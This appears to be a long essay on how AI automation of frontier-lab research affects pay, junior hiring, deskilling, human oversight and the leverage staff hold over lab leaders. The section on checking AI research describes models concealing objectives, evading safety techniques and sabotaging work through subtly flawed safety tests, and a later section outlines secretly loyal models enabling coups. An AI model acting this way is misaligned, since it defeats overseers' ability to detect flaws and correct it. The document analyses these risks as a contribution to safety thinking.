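In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had typically overestimated how many it used. If the largest training runs are smaller than people thought, a lab can run more experiments close to that size, and compute limits its researchers less. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his remark about algorithms because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better ones.

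### Which tasks AI takes over

It matters a great deal which tasks AI does, though the argument so far has treated them as interchangeable. Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compare two American jobs that both involve preventing collisions. The median crossing guard earns $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Most adults could quickly learn to help children across a road, but few people can direct aircraft because it takes years of training.

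If a machine takes over the easy parts of a job, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If the machine takes over the hard parts, more people can do what is left, and pay falls. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) illustrates this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over accounting clerks' routine calculation and data entry, leaving them with problems that needed more judgement. The number of accounting clerks fell and their pay rose. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled part of their work, keeping track of stock and prices, and were left with more of the physical handling. Their pay fell as more people took the job.

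*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) found the same pattern across American occupations over about four decades. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed expert tasks. Those changes were slow enough for people to retrain or retire, whereas agents went from writing little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it in about a year.

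Coding agents can raise or lower the value of a person's skills, depending on whether routine coding was the easy or the hard part of their job. For senior researchers, it was often a chore they had to finish before they could test an idea, so automating it leaves them more time for harder decisions. A junior engineer may have been hired mainly for the ability to write working code, and that skill can become less valuable when an agent can do the same work.

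Chip-level programming is an expert skill, which makes the pay for it more vulnerable to automation. A computer can check within minutes whether a kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs, so an agent can try thousands of versions. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries reduced the time needed to train a language model by 1 percent. If agents can write excellent kernels, a lab will no longer have to compete for the few people who can. It may still want someone for the smaller job of working out why a training run fails on a new kind of chip.

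Agents can already choose what to vary and compare in an experiment when they have a clear goal and a score. People are more useful when the goal is vague or the score is misleading. For example, if an agent raised a model's test results by 5 percent because the test questions had leaked into the training data, someone would have to notice. An engineer who can spot a bad comparison may be worth more as a result, but one who can only carry out a standard comparison has little left to offer.

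Research taste should gain the most value as long as AI lacks it, because each choice directs more compute and more agents. That also makes it the skill labs have the most reason to automate. In most of the cases Anthropic tested, models already picked a better next step than the researcher did. If they learned to choose whole research directions equally well, the people with the highest pay would lose their main advantage.

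Managing agents is a new kind of work. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that new work tends to create new areas of expertise that command higher pay, which partly offsets the jobs lost to automation. A researcher who can divide a project among 20 agents and catch their mistakes may earn such a premium. But the skill won't earn a premium if anyone can learn it in a few weeks.

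### How quickly technical skills lose value

Even an expert skill loses value if the technology changes. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how fast the skills employers wanted were changing. They describe a career as a race between learning on the job and obsolescence. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage over other graduates, but it shrinks rapidly, by more than half in the first ten years of work according to an earlier version of the paper. As these graduates gain experience, many move to occupations that change more slowly.

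Faster change makes experience less valuable even when AI replaces nobody. Suppose everyone at a lab learns ten units of know-how a year. If 5 percent of what they know becomes obsolete each year, someone with 15 years' experience has about 107 units and someone with three years' has about 29, a ratio of nearly four to one. If 25 percent becomes obsolete each year, they have about 40 and 23, a ratio of 1.7 to one.

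At frontier labs, this probably applies most to knowledge of particular tools. The workarounds someone learned in 2025 for the weaknesses of that year's coding agents are of little use now that agents can work for hours unattended. The ability to tell a real result from a lucky one should last longer, since the statistics haven't changed. That may be why Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on judgement than on technical knowledge of a field. However, Deming and Noray studied a period before large language models, when people still had to learn the new skills that employers wanted.

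### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how an expert's contribution can change during one project. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alpöge, now a mathematician at Anthropic, planned as a student to tackle it decades later and tried to learn every tool that might help. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement of November 20, 2026, which includes a timeline from October 6 to November 16.

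Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simplified version of the problem. He guided the project to a setting in the real problem where the same combination might work. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Much of the rest of the proof used an advanced area of number theory that he had not mastered. At one step, Claude suggested repeating a construction √*X* times, where *X* is the length of the sum they were studying. Alpöge expected the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

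Software has checked the proof, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed with no errors. A second, independently written checker also found none. The account of who contributed what comes from Alpöge. He works for the company that makes Claude, which gave him a reason to emphasise Claude's part, but he had an equally strong reason to emphasise his own.

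Observers drew opposite conclusions from the proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced it alone, and that a brilliant mathematician drove the process. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember it as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Alpöge's account partly supports both views. He says his expertise got the project to a point where Claude could continue, and then he could no longer keep up. Nobody knows whether Claude would have reached that point with a less knowledgeable partner, or with none.

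In an earlier project that Anthropic described, the experts joined at the end. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis it was given, but found a new result along the way and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined the work to understand it and see how it related to earlier research. In November, by contrast, Lean could confirm that the proof was correct before anyone understood it.

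That leaves experts to explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Terence Tao, another leading mathematician, had argued that summer that his field should care less about who proves something first and more about digesting proofs. AI can help with this too. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write an unfinished 265-page guide to the proof.

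Labs need elegant explanations less than mathematicians do, because a training method that works is valuable even if nobody knows why. Mowshowitz reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI. Some lab work can be tested this way, such as making kernels faster or lowering pretraining loss. But no program can check whether a model will behave safely in a situation nobody has tried, or whether a benchmark measures the right thing. Human expertise will probably stay valuable longest in that kind of work.

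### Hiring of junior staff

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing demand for some workers concerns those early in their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations after generative AI came into wide use. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and July 2025.

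The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and absent where they mostly use it to assist their own work. The theory of expertise would predict this if AI does the tasks employers used to give beginners. Pay changed much less than employment.

Other explanations are possible. American software job advertisements peaked in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and technology companies realised they had hired too many people during the pandemic. A tax change that year also made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same company, which rules out any shock that affects everyone there equally. They also got similar results when they excluded technology firms. But a company that is short of money may cut junior programmers before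 other junior staff, even without AI.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025) studied 285,000 American firms and used job advertisements to identify those adopting generative AI. From early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from hiring fewer juniors, not from dismissing more of them. However, these firms chose to adopt AI and may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

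In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet spread, but the change had begun before 2022. This is consistent with the payroll study, because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are too small a group to have much effect on national totals.

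None of these studies covers frontier labs separately. Anthropic's shift away from junior technical posts fits the pattern, but companies still compete hard for a few beginners, such as the most sought-after new graduates in China. A graduate with exceptional judgement can direct agents almost at once, but one who needs two years of simple tasks to develop that judgement may not be given those tasks.

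### How long could high pay last?

People who expect researchers to remain valuable can point out that automation has so far kept creating work for them. When agents write code faster, researchers run more experiments, and someone has to interpret the results. If the human share of the work shrinks gradually but never reaches zero, as in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, enough new compute could keep the same number of people busy indefinitely. Labs will also want people to choose goals and take responsibility for releases. Marcus's reading of the Riemann proof, that the strongest AI available still needed an outstanding expert to set its direction, supports this forecast. The forecast would be wrong if AI learned the new tasks as fast as they appeared.

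Others expect researchers' value to rise very high for a short period and then collapse. In the task model, output per person rises faster and faster as AI's share of tasks approaches 100 percent, and then people are suddenly unnecessary. 宁明亮Seerning makes a related argument about pay, using what he calls a bottleneck premium. Buyers pay extra for whatever is scarcest, so when the bottleneck moves, the people who earned the premium lose it even if they are as skilled as ever. If compute became the only bottleneck, the money that now goes to researchers would go to chipmakers and cloud companies.

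Something similar has already happened in chess. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters also used computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. For some years a person and a program together could beat a program alone. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner added almost nothing. Research often lacks the fixed rules and clear winners of chess, so researchers may have more time to adapt.

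The case for early obsolescence is that researchers could lose value long before AI can do everything. In the worked example, the lab stops needing more people when AI does 80 percent of the tasks. Forecasters have also expected AI progress to come much later than it did. In July, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and a week before the proof came they still expected it around 2035, according to Mowshowitz. The assumption that research taste will take ten years to automate could be just as far off. Young programmers may already be seeing the first effects of automation.

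Pay at the labs doesn't yet support this view. Anthropic's staff costs have recently grown even faster than its compute costs, mostly because of stock awards. A lab that thought its researchers would soon be unnecessary would have less reason to give them shares that vest over four years, although it might still do so to keep rivals from hiring them.

Rising pay doesn't show whether researchers will stay valuable or are earning a brief premium, because in either case the best researchers would earn more until AI can do their work. Their contracts would differ, though. A researcher who expects to be replaceable in two years has reason to ask for cash and fast vesting, and a lab that expects the same has reason to avoid long commitments. Google, Meta and OpenAI have all allowed some recruits to receive shares sooner, but competition for staff would explain that equally well.

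## What is lost if people stop doing the work themselves?

A lab may need a skill long after it has stopped paying extra for it, because someone has to notice and correct the machines' mistakes. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automated every task they could, which left the operators mostly to watch the system and take over when it failed.

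Taking over a plant is hard for someone who no longer runs it. An experienced operator brings the process smoothly to a new level with a few small adjustments, while an inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth around the target. A former expert who has only watched for several years may control the plant like a beginner. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which makes the work harder than usual.

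Watching an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task" because companies install computers to make some decisions better than people do. The person watching therefore can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

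When a machine does a task, experienced operators lose the skills they no longer practise, and their successors may never acquire them. Both are forms of deskilling. Bainbridge reported concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills. An organisation can also lose knowledge of how its own systems work as people leave, even if their replacements are just as able.

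### Experienced people out of practice

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious tissue on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 but still did some examinations without it. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

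Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the central figure is right, doctors working without AI missed adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one.

The study didn't randomly assign centres to receive AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the doctors may have been busier, or the patients may have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Three months is also a short time for 19 experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have paid less attention when the system was off. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, found the result surprising and suspected overreliance on AI, according to Rogelberg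 (2025). *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary by Okumura and colleagues on a different colonoscopy study, drew the opposite conclusion, as its title indicates.

Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. A researcher who supervises agents does work that is much closer to these mental tasks than to handling the controls.

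Engineers at Anthropic have noticed similar changes in themselves. Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). One engineer said they used to explore every setting of a new tool and could discuss it from memory, but now had to ask AI. Another said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, which is how people learn how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so they learn less.

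These are impressions from volunteers whose answers weren't anonymous, and nobody tested their skills. Some colleagues thought they were learning faster with Claude. But people did much more of the work themselves when the survey was done. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it, whereas Claude now writes about 90 percent of the company's code.

### Newcomers who never learn

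*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

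The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, though the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. On average, AI didn't make the programmers significantly faster, since some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

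Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39 percent |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35 percent |
| Had AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24 percent |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65 percent |
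| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68 percent |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86 percent |

The weighted average of these scores is about 51 percent, so the programmers without AI must have averaged about 66 percent. People who asked only about concepts therefore did about as well as people with no AI. But the groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better learners.

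Participants worked with one library for about an hour and took the quiz immediately afterwards. More than half of them had at least seven years' experience, so the results are better evidence of how experienced programmers learn a new tool than of how beginners learn to program. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, which do the work without requiring anyone to think of good questions.

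*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews other trials with mixed results. Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved practice scores by 48 percent, but the students who used it scored 17 percent lower than other students in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable harm in the exam. Barcaui found that students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

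Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a trial with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of that gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support any claim about how AI affects learning across the whole population, because the trials are small and the large datasets on AI use don't test what people can do without it.

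But frontier labs don't hire average learners. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed more signs of relying on AI improved more slowly, but this wasn't true of those who had been on teams for elite international contests. These contests don't allow AI, so they may select people who practise as well as use AI. A lab that tests its candidates without AI might benefit from the same selection.

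New staff also learn by asking senior colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers. In 12 of 13 accounts, AI had replaced questions to colleagues about how to write a piece of code, which syntax to use or which library to choose. The developers still asked senior staff about a project's conventions, business rules and overall design. One senior engineer told Anthropic it was sad that junior staff asked for help less often, but said the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Junior staff may still miss advice they wouldn't have thought to ask for, such as a warning about an approach that failed two years earlier.

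### How organisations forget

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that the world could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons even though the physics is in textbooks. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died, and anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it.

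Their evidence includes early attempts to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the design, with a sketch and measurements. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the project top priority, but the Soviet bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two sociologists acknowledge that the Soviet delay came partly from the difficulty of making plutonium in a country devastated by war, and that someone willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

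These cases show how little documents can teach a new team, but neither country had forgotten anything. The United States later forgot how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced in the 1980s for submarine missile warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material was faulty. They eventually discovered that the original depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed. The original workers couldn't have written this down, because they hadn't known the impurity mattered.

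The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that documents can't fully replace the understanding programmers build of why a program works as it does. He thought a program effectively dies when the team that understands it breaks up, even if the code still runs. If agents write and repair a lab's training software, the staff may never develop this understanding, and the lab can lose it even if nobody resigns.

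Unlike the Fogbank plant, a lab with agents keeps detailed records, including the code, the instructions people gave and logs of what the agents tried. A new model can read all of this much faster than a new employee could. The lab may therefore lose very little knowledge as long as it has a model it trusts to explain its systems.

### Checking research done by AI

Anthropic's IPO filing describes how that trust could fail. As Nolan reports, the filing warns that if the models writing the company's code and doing its safety research are misaligned, they could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

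Faults are harder to catch when an AI agent deliberately hides them, which the industrial equipment Bainbridge described could not do. Suppose an agent designs a safety test that a dangerous model can pass. The code runs and the charts look right, but the test leaves out something important. To notice the omission, a reviewer has to know what a good test would include, and people usually learn that by designing tests themselves.

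A moderate loss of skill can make such mistakes much more likely to get through. Suppose three people independently review each piece of research, and each catches 80 percent of serious flaws. All three then miss 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, of the flaws. If each catches only 60 percent, all three miss 0.4³, or 6.4 percent, eight times as many. If they all ask the same model for help, they may miss the same flaws, in which case a second or third reviewer adds little.

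People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude can erode those skills, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried much more about this problem than about being unable to code alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior engineer. The engineer said only someone with experience would have recognised it as a problem.

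A lab could make its agents easier to supervise by having them work more slowly and use methods that people can follow. Bainbridge recommended this for plants where operators had to check a computer's decisions in detail, even if the methods weren't the most efficient. But the lab would give up some of the speed it wanted from automation.

Labs measure their own use of AI much more closely than the skills of their staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. None of these measurements would show how well employees could spot a flaw or do the work without AI.

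### Working with the models switched off

If a lab finds that its models are sabotaging research, it may have to switch them off and leave its staff to continue without them. In the model of research tasks from the previous section, a lab whose AI does 90 percent of the tasks needs 500 people to test 5,000 ideas a year. Without AI, each idea takes a person a full year, so the same staff could test only 500. If they were so out of practice that they took twice as long, they could test 250.

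A lab whose staff could no longer do the work themselves would have a strong reason to keep using a model it didn't fully trust. If staff stay in practice, switching the model off is less disruptive, so managers may be more willing to do it.

How much this matters depends on whether the work can wait. Bainbridge distinguished between plants that operators can shut down and systems that someone has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. Most AI research can wait, as OpenAI's temporary shutdown of its container service in July 2026 showed. But while a lab investigates its own models, it still has to defend its network against intruders, and its customers still depend on its service. People would also have to do the investigation, or at least direct it.

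If a lab found a fault in its current model, it could go back to an older model instead of working without AI. That would preserve much of the lab's speed, but only if the older model didn't have the same fault. Both models might have it if they learned from the same flawed training tasks.

### Which skills can people afford to lose?

Programmers have given up many skills without missing them. Early programmers managed a computer's memory by hand and wrote instructions close to the ones the chip carries out. Programs called compilers now produce the chip's instructions, and few programmers could write them unaided. Some of Anthropic's engineers expect the same to happen with today's programming languages. One said their skills were fading, but that they no longer needed them and could get them back. Another thought getting rusty was worth worrying about only if coding would one day return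 to how it was before AI.

The comparison with compilers is weaker for research. A compiler follows fixed rules, and most programmers never run into a serious error in one. An agent has to interpret a vague request, and can produce something that runs perfectly but isn't what the person wanted. Also, only people who once had the skills can hope to recover them. A new employee who has always worked with agents would have to learn them from the beginning, possibly during an emergency.

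Computer-checked proofs, such as those in Lean, replace some human checking. But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A lab might prove, for example, that its training software never mixes up two users' data without learning anything about whether the resulting model is honest. Labs settle most of their research questions by experiment, with no theorem to prove.

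AI can also teach the skills it might otherwise erode. Besides the tutor that gave hints, Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, a very large effect. A lab could have new engineers attempt a repair first and then ask an agent to criticise it. But labs are in a hurry, and this takes longer than letting the agent do the repair.

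One engineer told Anthropic that they occasionally did a task themselves to stay sharp, even when they knew Claude could do it. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that isn't possible. A lab could build a kind of simulator from the records of past training runs, by showing engineers the early signs of an old failure and asking them to find the cause. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has seen, so Bainbridge thought they should be used to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also argued that people who operate the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

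Researchers can practice working without agents and lose little output. If agents make a researcher 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimated for Anthropic, working a day without them reduces that day's output by 60 percent. Doing this one day in every 20 would reduce total output by 3 percent, and the loss can't exceed 5 percent however much better agents become.

It may be hard to get people to work without AI. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 percent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The researchers solved the problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. A lab's staff have better reasons to cooperate than paid volunteers do, but deadlines may push them to use AI anyway.

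### Asking authors to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test whether people understand the research they submit. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee worried about a flood of submissions, a fall in their quality, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers.

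STOC now limits each author to five submissions, which it publishes with the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how. Every submission needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how it overcomes the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare the slides with AI, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

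Submissions to STOC roughly doubled despite the rules. The conference received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, but its public list shows 1,665. At 25 minutes each, the videos would take nearly 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Reviewers don't have to watch them, so the rule may work mainly by making authors prepare.

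An author could memorize a script written by AI, but someone who can explain a proof clearly for half an hour has probably learned a good deal about it. A lab could require a similar explanation before a result found by agents changes its main training run. Colleagues in the room could interrupt with questions, which would make this a harder test than a recorded explanation.

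## Who could restrain a lab's leaders if they no longer needed its staff?

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision in 2023 because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems did their jobs, a threat to resign would carry no weight, and neither would a refusal to take part in something harmful. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that this could let a few people seize power over a company or even a country. Their argument has four steps:

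1. Large projects, including harmful ones, need many people's work.
2. Those people can refuse, work slowly or tell outsiders.
3. AI systems that follow instructions can replace them.
4. Whoever controls the AI systems can then do things that the staff would have stopped.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and the three researchers think this need spreads power through society. They describe three ways AI could end that need, all of which could begin inside a frontier lab. Leaders could openly replace staff with systems loyal only to them. Somebody at a lab could train a model to serve its users normally while secretly favouring one person, and a government or army might later adopt that model. Or a few people could keep the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons design to themselves.

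A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose a plan needs *n* people, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98^*n*:

| People who have to cooperate | Chance that nobody exposes the plan |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2 percent |
| 50 | 36 percent |
| 5 | 90 percent |

Real people don't decide independently. Leaders choose helpers they trust and tell each of them only part of the plan, which makes exposure less likely. But people are also more likely to refuse when they see others refuse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, about 65 percent of volunteers gave what they believed were the strongest electric shocks. When two apparent fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 10 percent gave the strongest shocks. A thousand copies of one AI model have had the same training and would probably all refuse or all comply, so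 they would be roughly as much of a check on leaders as one person.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case that doesn't require anyone to plan a coup. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, unions lose leverage, and governments rely less on police and soldiers who might refuse an order.

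Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because companies that insist on close human supervision will lose to those that don't. On this account, executives may not gain the power that their staff lose. A chief executive whose agents make thousands of decisions an hour could stay formally in charge while understanding very little of what the company is doing.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after people because people make them money and because people can threaten their hold on power. They cite Silicon Valley's free meals and laundry, which companies provide because they need their engineers. They predict that firms will first stop hiring juniors, then lay off one level of staff after another until only the top executives are left.

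They compare the result to countries that live on oil. Governments there can neglect their citizens because they don't need to tax them, but not all do. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who compared the two countries, expect rulers to share more when they feel threatened. Norway already had a strong democracy when it found oil, and it has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from the revenue.

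If labs are like oil states, rules in place before a lab stops needing its staff are more likely to last than rules anyone tries to introduce later. The comparison is imperfect because a researcher can leave a lab much more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and can keep vested shares.

### How often has refusal stopped anything?

People have sometimes defeated a seizure of power within days by refusing to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank wouldn't release money, and millions of workers went on strike. Kapp gave up after four days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted within three hours to end martial law.

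These are famous cases in which refusal worked, however. *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts 457 attempted coups, of which 227 succeeded, so enough people cooperated about half the time. The count leaves out coups that plotters never attempted because they expected their own soldiers to refuse, so it probably understates how much refusal matters.

Employees have a mixed record of restraining leaders in companies too. In 2006, engineers at Volkswagen objected to software that made diesel cars run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. According to the company's later plea agreement with American prosecutors, a supervisor told them to go ahead and not get caught. The cheating lasted until 2015, after university researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010)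 credits employees with exposing 17 percent of the frauds it studied at large American companies from 1996 to 2004, more than auditors or the stock market regulator.

Staff at frontier labs have only a short record of restraining leaders. Their pressure has contributed to a few changes in contracts and policy, but its greatest success, in 2023, was restoring a chief executive whom the board had tried to restrain. Replacing staff with AI would therefore remove a check that often fails. The loss could still matter a great deal, because even a check that works one time in five may deter leaders who can't predict when it will work.

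### Owners, suppliers, customers and governments

Directors can dismiss an executive without engineers' help, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, though Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Directors also have to know what is happening. Today an engineer can warn them that an executive's report is false, whereas in an automated lab they might hear only from the executive and the executive's AI systems.

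Suppliers can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, which then went offline for about a month. A lab that rents its chips could lose access to them the same way, but Google is less exposed because it designs its own chips and owns many of its data centres. Suppliers would also lose business, so few would lightly cut off a customer with computing commitments as large as Anthropic's.

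Customers have less power over a lab with large savings. Anthropic's savings could pay for more than five years of staff and compute at its early 2026 rate of spending, even with no revenue. But its costs are rising quickly and its computing commitments are far larger than its savings, so it still needs customers and investors. It would need them less if its models could earn money directly, for example by trading shares.

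Governments are the strongest of these checks because they can seize a company's computers or arrest its executives. But they first have to find out what a lab is doing, and they often learn this from employees. A government could also be the danger, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the threat from heads of state as well as lab executives. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects national security agencies to take more control of frontier AI whether or not anyone wants them to. He proposes dividing that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside organisations.

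### Would leverage fade slowly or end at once?

The earlier model of research tasks gives one answer. In it, a lab has 1,000 staff and enough compute to test 5,000 ideas a year. If it keeps all 1,000, and any of them can do the remaining human tasks, a growing number can quit without slowing its research:

| Share of tasks AI does | People the lab needs | People who could quit without slowing research |
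|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 1,000 | 0 |
| 90 percent | 500 | 500 |
| 98 percent | 100 | 900 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 1,000 |

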